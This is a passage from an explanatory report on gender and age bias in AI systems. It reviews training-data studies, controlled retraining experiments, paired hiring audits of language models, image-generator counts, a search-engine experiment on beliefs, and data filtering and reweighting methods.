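
Post-training raised women's share in almost every job, but the ranking of jobs by that share changed less than the overall share did. In the final version of the first OLMo, women's share was about 51 percentage points higher than in Dolma for architecture and engineering, but only 10 points higher for construction and 7 points higher for repair work. In OLMo 3, carpenters and mechanics were still the workers least likely to be women.

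The shift could still have come from the data, because example answers and preference pairs are training data too. A few thousand stories about workers might affect how a model writes such stories more than millions of gendered words in other contexts do. Timing could also matter. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that data a model encounters later in training influences its behavior more. Guilbeault and colleagues' claim may therefore hold if "data" includes everything a model learned from. That broader claim is much harder to check, since counting words in a web corpus covers only the first stage of training.

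### Comparing models trained on different data

Comparing many models gives a second kind of evidence. Ghate and colleagues compared their 131 CLIP models using a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The factors were the dataset, its size, the model's architecture and its number of parameters. Only the choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect on bias.

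The outcome was an effect size from association tests like those for word embeddings, where a higher number means a stronger link between one group and pleasant words or pictures. These are the increases compared with models trained on CC12M:

| Dataset | Increase in effect size |
|---|---|
| DFN (pairs selected by a neural network) | 0.61 |
| CommonPool | 0.40 |
| DataComp | 0.36 |
| OpenAI's original CLIP data | 0.35 |
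| LAION | 0.33 |

CC12M's captions have a generic word for "person" in place of people's names, which Ghate and colleagues suggest may have reduced bias. DFN's filter selects image-caption pairs that make models more accurate, and models trained on its selection had the strongest associations. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for accuracy can make bias worse.

The regression doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it pools all 26 tests, and some of them have nothing to do with people. They check whether a model finds flowers more pleasant than insects, or musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. More accurate models should make these distinctions more sharply, and in this study they generally did. For gender and race, the links with accuracy were weaker, absent or reversed. So DFN's high score may partly reflect that its models learned more about things like insects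 and weapons.

The finding that architecture doesn't matter also has a narrow basis. All 131 models learn by matching pictures with captions and use the same broad type of text network, and all but 17 use the same type of image network. The study varied the data much more than the design, so it can't refute Hooker. It does show that a developer choosing among existing CLIP models should pay more attention to the dataset than to the model's size.

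Lower scores on such tests don't guarantee fairer results later. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a 2022 study of language models in which reducing these internal associations before fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) did little to prevent discriminatory outcomes.

### Retraining with one thing changed

A controlled experiment can separate the effects of training data from those of model design. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 language models that differed only in their mix of training text. It also compared 10 smaller models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data.

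The team measured bias with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, on which a score of 50% means no preference for stereotyped sentences. (Both benchmarks have faults, but a fault that affects every model equally matters less in a comparison.) Five of the models learned from different mixtures of Dolma and DCLM, another corpus of web text:

| Share of the text from DCLM | StereoSet score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
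| 25% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 63.5% |
| All | 61.9% |

The scores don't rise steadily down the table, as we would expect if DCLM contained more stereotypes than Dolma. They span 2.5 points. The scores of the models that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, so five such models would typically span about 2 points. Most of the variation in the table could therefore be chance.

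Removing one source at a time also had mixed effects. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. A filter that kept the top 10% of documents by quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Scores for individual types of bias were even less stable. For stereotypes about physical appearance, changing only the seed moved the CrowS-Pairs score by as much as 19 points.

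All of the mixtures consisted largely of English web text, so replacing one with another may leave most of the stereotypes in place. The experiment shows that choosing a different web corpus is an unreliable way to reduce bias, but it didn't test changing how the text describes people, which *Rewriting History* does by swapping pronouns near professions.

Yahia and colleagues also tracked when bias appears in a small OLMo 2 model. It rose fastest in the first 7% of pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from its main corpus. For each test sentence, they calculated how much more often the stereotyped words appear together in the training text than the alternative words do. This difference predicted the model's preferences after only 2,000 training steps, even when they accounted for word frequency and sentence length, but it didn't predict the preferences of an untrained model.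 This is stronger evidence that the bias came from the training text than a correlation in a finished model would be, because the match with the text developed as the model learned from it.

Bias scores changed little after that, including during post-training. To test whether the underlying associations had changed, the team scrambled the part of the input that named the group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored parts of the model's internal calculations using values from the version before or after post-training. Both sets of values brought back about the same amount of the preference, so post-training had largely kept the original associations.

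This is compatible with the OLMo 3 stories because the two studies measured different things. Each StereoSet pair contains two descriptions of the same group, such as Italians as lazy or as diligent. Post-training can therefore raise the number of women in a model's stories without changing which of two descriptions of a woman it rates as more likely, leaving most stereotypes about women intact.

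Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective remedies need to act during pretraining. The timing of bias supports this, but their retraining results show that choosing the right change would be hard. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

### Predicting bias before training

Biderman and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers too often measure bias in a finished model and then patch it. They want theories that predict bias from the training setup, just as developers can already predict a language model's average error from its size and computing budget. Developers could then correct a training run that was going wrong, and eventually design the training to produce a chosen result.

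Biderman and colleagues describe the open problem of choosing what share of an image generator's training pictures should show women. Suppose a developer wants the share of women the generator draws in each profession to match US labor statistics. Under the hypothetical rule in the earlier example, a target of 40% would require about 43% women in the data. But nobody has established such a rule for a real generator, and Biderman and colleagues write that simply matching the data to the target is not enough.

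Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that a single share might not work, because women's share of the mechanics in the training pictures depended on whether the count included captions that state a gender. A developer would have to decide which captions to balance and account for guidance, the text network and users' wording.

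## Testing finished products and their effect on users

Most companies don't publish the training data behind their products, so outsiders can usually test only what a product does. The standard method is a paired test. A researcher sends two requests that are identical except for a name or a stated gender, repeats this many times, and compares the answers. Any consistent difference must come from the detail that changed.

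Economists first used the method on employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to language models. The study showed each model a real job posting and an invented applicant, and asked whether to offer a phone interview, "yes" or "no". To test for gender bias, it gave each model 48,048 pairs of applicants, each a woman and a man with the same age, education and work history.

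Only pairs with two different answers reveal a preference. GPT-3.5, a 2023 OpenAI model, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827:

gap = (1,750 − 827) / 48,048 ≈ 1.9 percentage points in favor of men

If gender made no difference, about half of these 2,577 split decisions, or roughly 1,290, would favor the man. Chance would rarely change that number by more than about 50, so 1,750 is clear evidence of a preference for the man.

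The standard in a paired test is equal treatment, so the researcher does not need census data or the training data. But names are also associated with age, class and ethnicity, so a careless choice of names can produce a gap that has little to do with gender.

### How the wording changes the result

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested how much a bias score depends on the prompt. They gave six open language models short texts about people with traits such as long hair or a moustache, and measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". They then varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. Their measure of the change is

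shift = ½ × (change in "he" + change in "she" + change in "they")

ignoring plus and minus signs. If a model's probabilities for the three pronouns go from 60%, 30% and 10% to 30%, 30% and 40%, the shift is 0.3, because 30% of the probability has moved. For most of the models, the average shift was about 0.5. Prompts that looked more like a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When the researchers added references to gender to two published bias tests, the scores changed and sometimes reversed direction.

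Some of this shift is unsurprising, because asking for "the word" that comes to mind differs from asking for "the gendered pronoun". Still, a score from one wording doesn't show how a model behaves in general. The models may simply have learned that texts about gender bias use "they" more often, and Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models detected that they were being tested.

The scoring method also affects the results. Shifts were larger when the researchers counted the pronouns a model chose than when they used its probabilities, since a small change in probability can switch which pronoun the model chooses.

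Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for similar problems in tests of hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model ranked four applications that differed only in names signaling race, it always ranked them equal. But it also did so when only a hobby or neighborhood differed, so the ties don't show that it had set race aside. When asked what such requests were for, the models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias.

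The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models then described only 2% of the requests as bias tests. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race and gender showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 places. That was about twice the largest effect of race or gender, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that list position matters more.

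One of the researchers' own checks was misleading because they had accidentally assigned Black names to weaker applications. In that check, which used reworded instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names averaged 3.43. When the researchers distributed the names evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

### The résumé test in the Nature study

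Guilbeault and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT treats women as younger than men. In June 2024 they had the model GPT-4o mini write résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. They generated 20 résumés for each combination of occupation and name, 34,560 in total. They asked the model to include a date of birth, a graduation date and the number of years of relevant experience.

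| Feature of the résumé | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Age | 1.6 years younger |
| Graduation | 1.3 years more recent |
| Relevant experience | 0.92 years less |

The choice of names doesn't explain the result. In a separate batch, the model invented applicants and stated their gender, and the women were 1.3 years younger than the men. Since women and men in the US workforce have similar ages, this gap is probably a distortion, though it is small compared with the 6.5-year gap between actresses and actors on IMDb.

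The researchers then had the same model score each résumé from 1 to 100. Scores rose by 0.04 points for each additional year of age, so a résumé for a 55-year-old would score 1.2 points more than one for a 25-year-old. The 1.6-year age gap between women and men would lower women's scores by about 0.06 of a point relative to men's.

Each additional year of age also raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points more over 30 years. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored above young men. Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge that young men may therefore be at a disadvantage too.

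Differences this small could still affect who gets an interview. The predicted scores in the article's chart all lie between about 94 and 98, so in a large pool one point could move an applicant many places up or down the ranking. But an employer who sets a pass mark of 80 would see no effect.

A more serious weakness is that the scoring stage isn't a paired test. The model scored résumés it had written itself, and older applicants' résumés would normally list more experience. A scorer that ignored age and rewarded experience would produce the same link between age and score. To separate the effects of age and experience, researchers would have to change only the name and the dates that reveal age in each résumé.

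### Hiring audits with opposite results

Many other audits have found that language models favor women. *JobFair* (2024) had ten models assess real, anonymized résumés, and seven were biased against men in at least one industry, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). The 2026 paper also describes a study by Rozado in which 22 models tended to favor women across 70 professions.

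*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two more studies, both from 2025. An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details to a hiring task led models to favor Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Simple instructions to avoid bias didn't prevent this.

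The model's version is one reason for the disagreement. In Gao, Jiang and Yan's test of 13 models, only GPT-3.5 significantly favored men. Ten of the other twelve, all from 2024 or later, favored women by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points. The remaining two, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear preference.

Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and later brought them closer to it. This fits the effects of post-training on OLMo, but they didn't test it. A single model from 2023 is also weak evidence about a whole generation of models.

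Results also depend on the task. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. The estimate for men was higher in every model, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions differed in wording as well as in name and gender. Women's résumés contained words such as "empathetic" and men's contained words such as "decisive", so the main result doesn't isolate the effect of gender.

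When both versions used the same descriptive words, the name, title and pronouns raised estimates for men in three of four models prompted to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. Where this effect was clear, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

Even a single model can appear biased in both directions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hire Me or Not?*, used a series of questions about people and occupations and found that GPT-4o mini favored women. The table combines their result with others for the same model:

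| Task given to GPT-4o mini | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a résumé for a named applicant | Women are 1.6 years younger |
| Score those résumés | Young women score above young men, and older men score highest |
| Answer questions about people and occupations | Women favored |
| Estimate a salary, as a regular recruiter | $899 more for men on average |

These results are compatible. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them.

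Forcing a choice between two equal candidates can make a slight preference look extreme. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) gave several open models 332,044 job advertisements from India and asked them to choose between an equally qualified woman and man. The share of callbacks that went to women ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. A model that always gives its most likely answer could pick the man every time, even if it assigned that answer a probability of only 51%. The 1.4% figure would matter a great deal to an employer who used Ministral this way, but it doesn't show that the model rates women far below men.

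A test can also find equal treatment in one part of an answer and stereotypes in another. In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates under 35. The jobs didn't differ significantly between women and men, though 24 profiles are too few to rule out a moderate difference. But adjectives about relationships and emotions, such as "empathetic", appeared 27 times for women and 11 for men, while adjectives about leadership appeared 13 times for women and 25 for men.

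### Age and gender together in newer models

In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true.

The large hiring audits of 2026 can't show whether models treat older women worse than older men. Gao, Jiang and Yan gave both applicants in a pair the same age. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't vary age, and neither did Keita and colleagues. Ullasci and colleagues left out everyone aged 35 or over.

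*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) varied the gender and era of first names separately. Five small open models were asked to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two names. Some pairs had a female and a male name from the same decade, while others had a name popular in the 1980s and one popular in the 2010s. All five models leaned toward female names, and four leaned toward the older names. Listing a name first had a larger effect than either gender or era, multiplying the odds that the model would choose it by 2.5 to 22, depending on the model.

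The preference for older names may not be a bias. Several sentences concerned taxes, retirement savings or a 20th high school reunion, and most people with names from the 2010s are still children. The test also didn't measure whether this preference was weaker for women, the pattern Guilbeault and colleagues found in ChatGPT's scores.

Stories can show what age a model gives a main character when the prompt doesn't specify one. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, collected 594 short stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 on everyday subjects such as online banking and making friends. A third of the stories came from prompts that gave no age. In these, the main character's median age was 30, and only 6% of main characters were between 40 and 59. Another language model estimated most of these ages from clues such as career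 stage, but the median was also 30 among the stories that stated the character's age.

When the study's prompt asked for a story about an older adult, Gemini named the main character Arthur in 64 of 66 stories, so almost all of these characters were men, judging by the name. The study didn't compare women and men, and this may be specific to Gemini, since the Margaret in the paper's title comes from a Llama story. The pattern still shows how a system can leave out older women without describing any of them negatively.

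### Stable Diffusion and newer image generators

Testing an image generator usually means counting who appears when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures with four versions of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and five wordings of the prompt. Overall, 76.4% of the pictures showed men. They then subtracted women's share of each occupation in US labor statistics from their share of the pictures. Their averages for all jobs and for mostly female jobs imply the last column:

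| Version | Women in the pictures | Gap, all 20 jobs | Gap, mostly female jobs | Gap, mostly male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.0% | −27.1 points | −41.1 points | −13.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22.7% | −27.6 points | −39.8 points | −15.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19.0% | −31.2 points | −45.9 points | −16.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 29.9% | −20.4 points | −26.0 points | −14.8 points |

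These gaps measure distortion, not amplification. Across these jobs, women's share in the labor statistics averages almost exactly 50%, so a comparison with equal shares would give nearly the same overall gaps.

Version 3 improved only in mostly female jobs, where women's share rose from about 35% in Stable Diffusion XL to 55%. In mostly male jobs, it stayed near 5%. The gap in those jobs looks smaller only because women actually hold about 20% of them, so the shortfall cannot exceed 20 points.

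Some of the largest errors concern jobs that women and men hold in similar numbers. Women are 48% of scientists in the labor statistics but 1 to 18% of those in the pictures, depending on the version. The workforce figure combines fields as different as physics and psychology, but even physics is about 20% female.

The results also depended on the wording of the prompt, and more so in newer versions. The standard deviation of the share of men across the five wordings rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3. The settings may also have affected the comparison, because Gupta and Brown used the same guidance scale throughout and made every picture at 512 by 512 pixels, although the two newest versions are designed for larger pictures.

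The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five jobs, with 20 pictures each. The figures for each job add up to 70 pictures of men out of 100, compared with about 84% for Stable Diffusion. The paper gives 68.5% for GPT-image-1, which is impossible with 100 pictures. The researchers chose these five jobs because the Stable Diffusion versions had produced the most stereotyped pictures for them, so almost any other generator would look better in this comparison.

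*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) covered more companies and found systematic gender and ethnicity bias in five image generators, including Midjourney v6.1, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev. Human ratings of the pictures only partly agreed with the standard bias measures, so a generator could score better on those measures without looking much fairer to its users. These generators all date from before 2026, so the results may not apply to the latest ones.

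### Children's stories about animals

Talking animals have no real-world sex ratio to use as a benchmark, so University of Washington researchers compared AI models with human writers, as described in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). They asked six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1, to continue a story in which an animal says that it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store.

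In 23,800 responses, 57% of the animals were neutral or had no stated gender, 41% were male and 2% were female. Among the animals with a gender, about 95% were male. Cats were female more often than any other animal, but only 7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 made 63% and 65% of their animals male, while OLMo 3 made only 12% male and left 85% neutral.

In an earlier project, about 1,300 people had continued similar stories, and they too made every kind of animal male more often than female. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that companies steer their models toward neutral wording to avoid bias, and that this unintentionally removes female characters. She says that the models amplify human biases, but nobody counted the male and female animals in the models' training text.

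An auditor who uses only one test for gender bias can reach the wrong conclusion about how a model would do on another, as OLMo 3 shows. In Gadhia and colleagues' stories about workers, in most jobs the finished version of OLMo 3 chose women more often than their share of the workforce would predict, but at most about 3% of its animals were female.

### The Google search experiment

In an experiment on November 10, 2023, Guilbeault and colleagues used Google Images to study whether skewed content changes what people believe, which product tests don't show. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 500 Americans, of whom 459 finished. Each participant was assigned 22 occupations at random from a list of 54.

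The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group searched for pictures of each occupation, uploaded one, labeled the person's gender, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. Control participants searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating the same ages. They also said which gender they thought was more common in each occupation.

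| Comparison | Difference in estimated age |
|---|---|
| Uploaded a woman, compared with uploaded a man | 5.46 years younger |
| Uploaded a woman, compared with the control group | 1.75 years younger |
| Uploaded a man, compared with the control group | 0.64 years older |
| Control group: jobs they thought mostly female, compared with mostly male | 2.15 years younger |
| Additional gap in the group that searched for occupations | 0.84 years |

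The first figure, a 5.46-year gap, is hard to reconcile with the next two, which put the estimates only 2.39 years apart. According to the article, the larger gap holds occupation constant, but it may still include some differences between occupations, since people probably upload images of women more often for "fashion model" than for "chief executive officer".

The 5.46 years can't all be an effect of the pictures, because people who had seen no pictures of workers already gave lower ages for jobs they associated with women (fourth row). After allowing for that belief and for differences between occupations and between participants, 0.84 years remains. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.4 years, so the exposure effect is probably real but could be very small.

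Even that estimate doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a woman or a man. The researchers randomly assigned people to search for occupations or for unrelated things, but participants chose their own pictures. Someone who already thinks of dancers as young women may choose a picture of a young woman and also guess a low age. Randomly assigning who saw a woman and who saw a man would have ruled this out. The researchers also asked for the estimates right after each search, so the experiment doesn't show how long any effect lasts.

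The evidence on hiring is weaker than the article's abstract suggests. In the control group, people recommended hiring at younger ages in occupations they associated with women (a correlation of 0.58 across the 54 occupations). These participants hadn't searched for pictures of workers, so the correlation reveals an existing belief and can't show that searching changed their preferences.

The experiment gives reasonable evidence that looking up pictures of workers on a search engine can shift people's beliefs about age. It doesn't show that Google's ranking made the skew worse, because no group saw the same web pictures in a different order.

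The experiment is weaker evidence about AI, since none of its participants were asked to use a chatbot or an image generator. A generated picture might have a similar effect if people treat it like a photograph, or a weaker one if they know the person in it isn't real. Advice from a chatbot could have a different effect. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research in which biased job recommendations from language models altered people's decisions and narrowed their choices. A direct test for image generators would randomly assign people to see a generator's usual pictures, a rebalanced set or unrelated pictures, then ask everyone the same questions about workers' ages.

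## Changing the data: filters, rebalancing, consented collections and synthetic material

Developers can change what a model learns by filtering material out of a web dataset, changing how much each item counts in training, collecting new material or generating it. Filtering is the most common method, but developers mostly use it for reasons other than social bias, such as removing pornography or pictures with useless captions. This filtering can make the dataset more socially biased as a side effect.

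### OpenAI's filter for sexual and violent pictures

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, after removing violent and sexual ones. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, staff labeled a few hundred examples for each category, trained classifiers on them, and kept adding labels for pictures that were hard to classify. They chose a strict cut-off because they preferred losing harmless pictures to keeping harmful ones. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly pictures that broke no rule.

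To see what else the filter did, the company trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy generated more men than women, and the second generated almost only men. The filter also reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%.

OpenAI suggests two explanations. The dataset may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may be biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* mentions both problems again for the next version.

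An invented dataset shows how much difference these two percentages make:

| | Before the filter | After the filter | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 500 women, 500 men | 430 women, 470 men | 50% → 47.8% |
| CEOs | 200 women, 800 men | 172 women, 752 men | 20% → 18.6% |

A drop from 20% to 18.6% is far too small to explain the change in GLIDE's pictures of CEOs. To bring women down to 5% without losing any men, the filter would have to remove 79% of the pictures of female CEOs. If the filter removed pictures of women at the same rate everywhere, guidance would not magnify the small drop either, because it exaggerates only the difference between prompted and unprompted pictures. The filter probably removed pictures of women at a higher rate among CEOs than elsewhere, but OpenAI gives no count for captions about CEOs.

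The same filter could also reduce an age-gender skew. Suppose 300 of the 500 women are under 40, and the filter removes 20% of them but only 5% of the older women. It would remove 14% of all women, and the share of women under 40 would fall from 60% to 56%. OpenAI didn't count ages, so nobody outside the company knows whether this happened.

### Undoing the filter's effect

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting, which means multiplying the training penalty for some pictures so that they count for more. The company trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full dataset or the filtered one, then calculated

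weight = P(full dataset | picture) / P(filtered dataset | picture)

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that a picture came from the full dataset, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Pictures that resemble the removed ones therefore count for more. OpenAI kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one could have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filter had made rarer.

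The weights brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" to within about 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. But the unfiltered model also drew mostly male CEOs. This kind of reweighting restores the original skew, which OpenAI didn't try to remove.

OpenAI later added a fix that didn't change the training data. It applies to prompts that describe a person without giving a race or gender, and Biderman and colleagues write that it worked by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the fix. The fix didn't change the model's associations, so anyone who used the model without the added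 words would get the same kinds of pictures as before.

### Word lists for text

C4, the cleaned English extract of Common Crawl, leaves out every document that contains a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions.

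The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430, probably because a longer document is more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. The rest included medical, scientific, legal and political texts. Documents that mention a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues checked some of these by hand and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless, so most of the documents they checked contained the kind of material the list was meant to catch.

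They also used software to estimate the dialect of each document:

| Most likely dialect | Share removed by the word list | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The removal rates are very unequal, but African American English made up only about 0.11% of the documents even before the word list was applied, as calculated from the table. Most of its scarcity has other causes, such as who publishes web pages, C4's earlier filters, or the software used to detect dialects, which was trained on tweets and may not recognize dialects in longer, more formal writing.

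*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested C4's word list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The word list flagged 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It also flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure how much text about women the list would remove. For example, if a word list flags 61 of 1,000 sentences about women and 61 of 1,000 about men, it treats both groups the same. But if the four filters together flag 100 of the sentences about women and 130 of those about men, the list's rates will be 61% and 47%. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of unequal removal than C4's dialect figures.

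Two students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones that filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so this figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong in general.

### Quality filters

Other filters score how well written or useful a text is. Those trained on Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit tend to favor writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Software that identifies languages also makes more mistakes on minority dialects, so a step meant to keep only English can discard text written in minority dialects of English.

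A quality score can depend on something irrelevant. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that one classifier scored documents partly by their length. It also found that such filters work mainly by removing the worst text, and that the text they keep doesn't closely resemble the examples of good text used to train them.

Developers may be able to filter less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a standard set of filters kept only 13% of the text, yet models were "surprisingly resilient" when trained on text that such filters would discard. The study measured the models' capabilities, and looser filters would also let in more abuse and pornography. Still, the results weaken the argument that a good model requires such strict filters.

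### Filtering pictures with CLIP

LAION and DataComp keep an image-caption pair only if CLIP gives it a high enough score. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool and kept the top 30%. They then ran Amazon's face software on a sample and found about 11,000 pictures with exactly one face.

Before filtering, there were 142 male faces for every 100 female ones. Afterward there were 164, so men's share rose from about 59% to 62%. A second method of labeling gender gave a smaller change in the same direction.

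The effect also depended on age. Female faces were more common than male ones among the youngest people, and male faces were more common above age 20. In both age groups, the filter removed a smaller share of the more common gender, which strengthened the link between women and youth. This is the most direct evidence that a step in building web datasets enlarges the age-gender skew, though it relies on software's estimates of age.

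CLIP's own stereotypes may also affect which pictures the filter keeps. Captions with "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass the filter if they also contained a word for men, and those with "queen" or "valentines" if they contained a word for women. Hong and colleagues picked these examples from the words with the widest gaps, so a few may be due to chance.

The filter also changes how the remaining captions describe people. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, compared with 48% for English captions in general. A filter that keeps captions naming a visible gender at a higher rate widens the mismatch Seshadri and colleagues found between LAION's captions and the prompts people type.

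English captions rose from 35.5% of the pool to about 57% of what remained after filtering. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on a dataset for training vision-language models, cites research in which keeping only English image-text pairs raised scores on Western benchmarks but made models worse on pictures from underrepresented socioeconomic groups. A developer who chooses a filter by its benchmark scores could miss that decline.

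Hong and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's bias may not be the only cause of the unequal rates. If older women appear more often on websites with poor captions, even an unbiased filter would remove more of their pictures. The filtered dataset would have the same skew either way, but improving CLIP would not fix a skew caused by poor captions.

### Why balancing gender can leave an age-gender skew

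To rebalance a dataset, developers can reweight it, as OpenAI did, or resample it by dropping items from large groups or repeating items from small ones. Dropping items wastes data, while repeating items or giving them large weights trains the model heavily on the same few people.

Suppose a dataset has 400 women and 600 men. To even out the totals, a developer multiplies the weight of each woman's picture by 1.25 and of each man's by about 0.83. Each cell shows the number of faces before and after:

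| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 320 → 400 | 80 → 100 |
| Men | 240 → 200 | 360 → 300 |

There are now 500 women and 500 men, but 80% of the women and 40% of the men are still under 40. Every woman received the same weight, so the mix of ages among women couldn't change.

Balancing age as well doesn't solve the problem if the developer checks only the totals for each gender and age group. The smallest adjustment that gives 500 women, 500 men, 500 people under 40 and 500 older people would leave about 355 younger women, 145 older women, 145 younger men and 355 older men. The dataset would pass an audit of those totals, but 71% of the women and only 29% of the men would be under 40.

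The developer has to balance the four combinations of age and gender. If each combination counted as 250 pictures, every picture of an older woman would count 3.1 times and every picture of an older man 0.7 times. If the 80 pictures of older women mostly show actresses, the model will learn three times as much about older actresses and no more about older nurses. The weights also depend on age labels, which software often gets wrong.

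### Balanced labels and hidden cues

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing a dataset by gender removes bias amplification in image recognition. They removed images from COCO, which labels everyday objects, and imSitu, which labels activities, until each object or activity appeared about equally often with women and men.

To measure bias, they trained a second network to guess the gender of the person in a picture only from a list of labels. If pictures with plates mostly show women, the word "plate" helps the network guess. They compared how well it guessed from the true labels with how well it guessed from the first model's labels. To make the comparison fair, they added random mistakes to the true labels until those were only as accurate as the first model's.

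| Training pictures | Correct guesses from true labels | Correct guesses from the model's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

After balancing, the true labels predicted gender barely better than chance (50%). The model's output still revealed gender, and the difference between the two hardly changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that models use unlabeled things in the pictures. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model can treat a child as a sign of cooking. If children also appear more often with women, the model will predict cooking for women too often, even when the dataset has equal numbers of female and male cooks.

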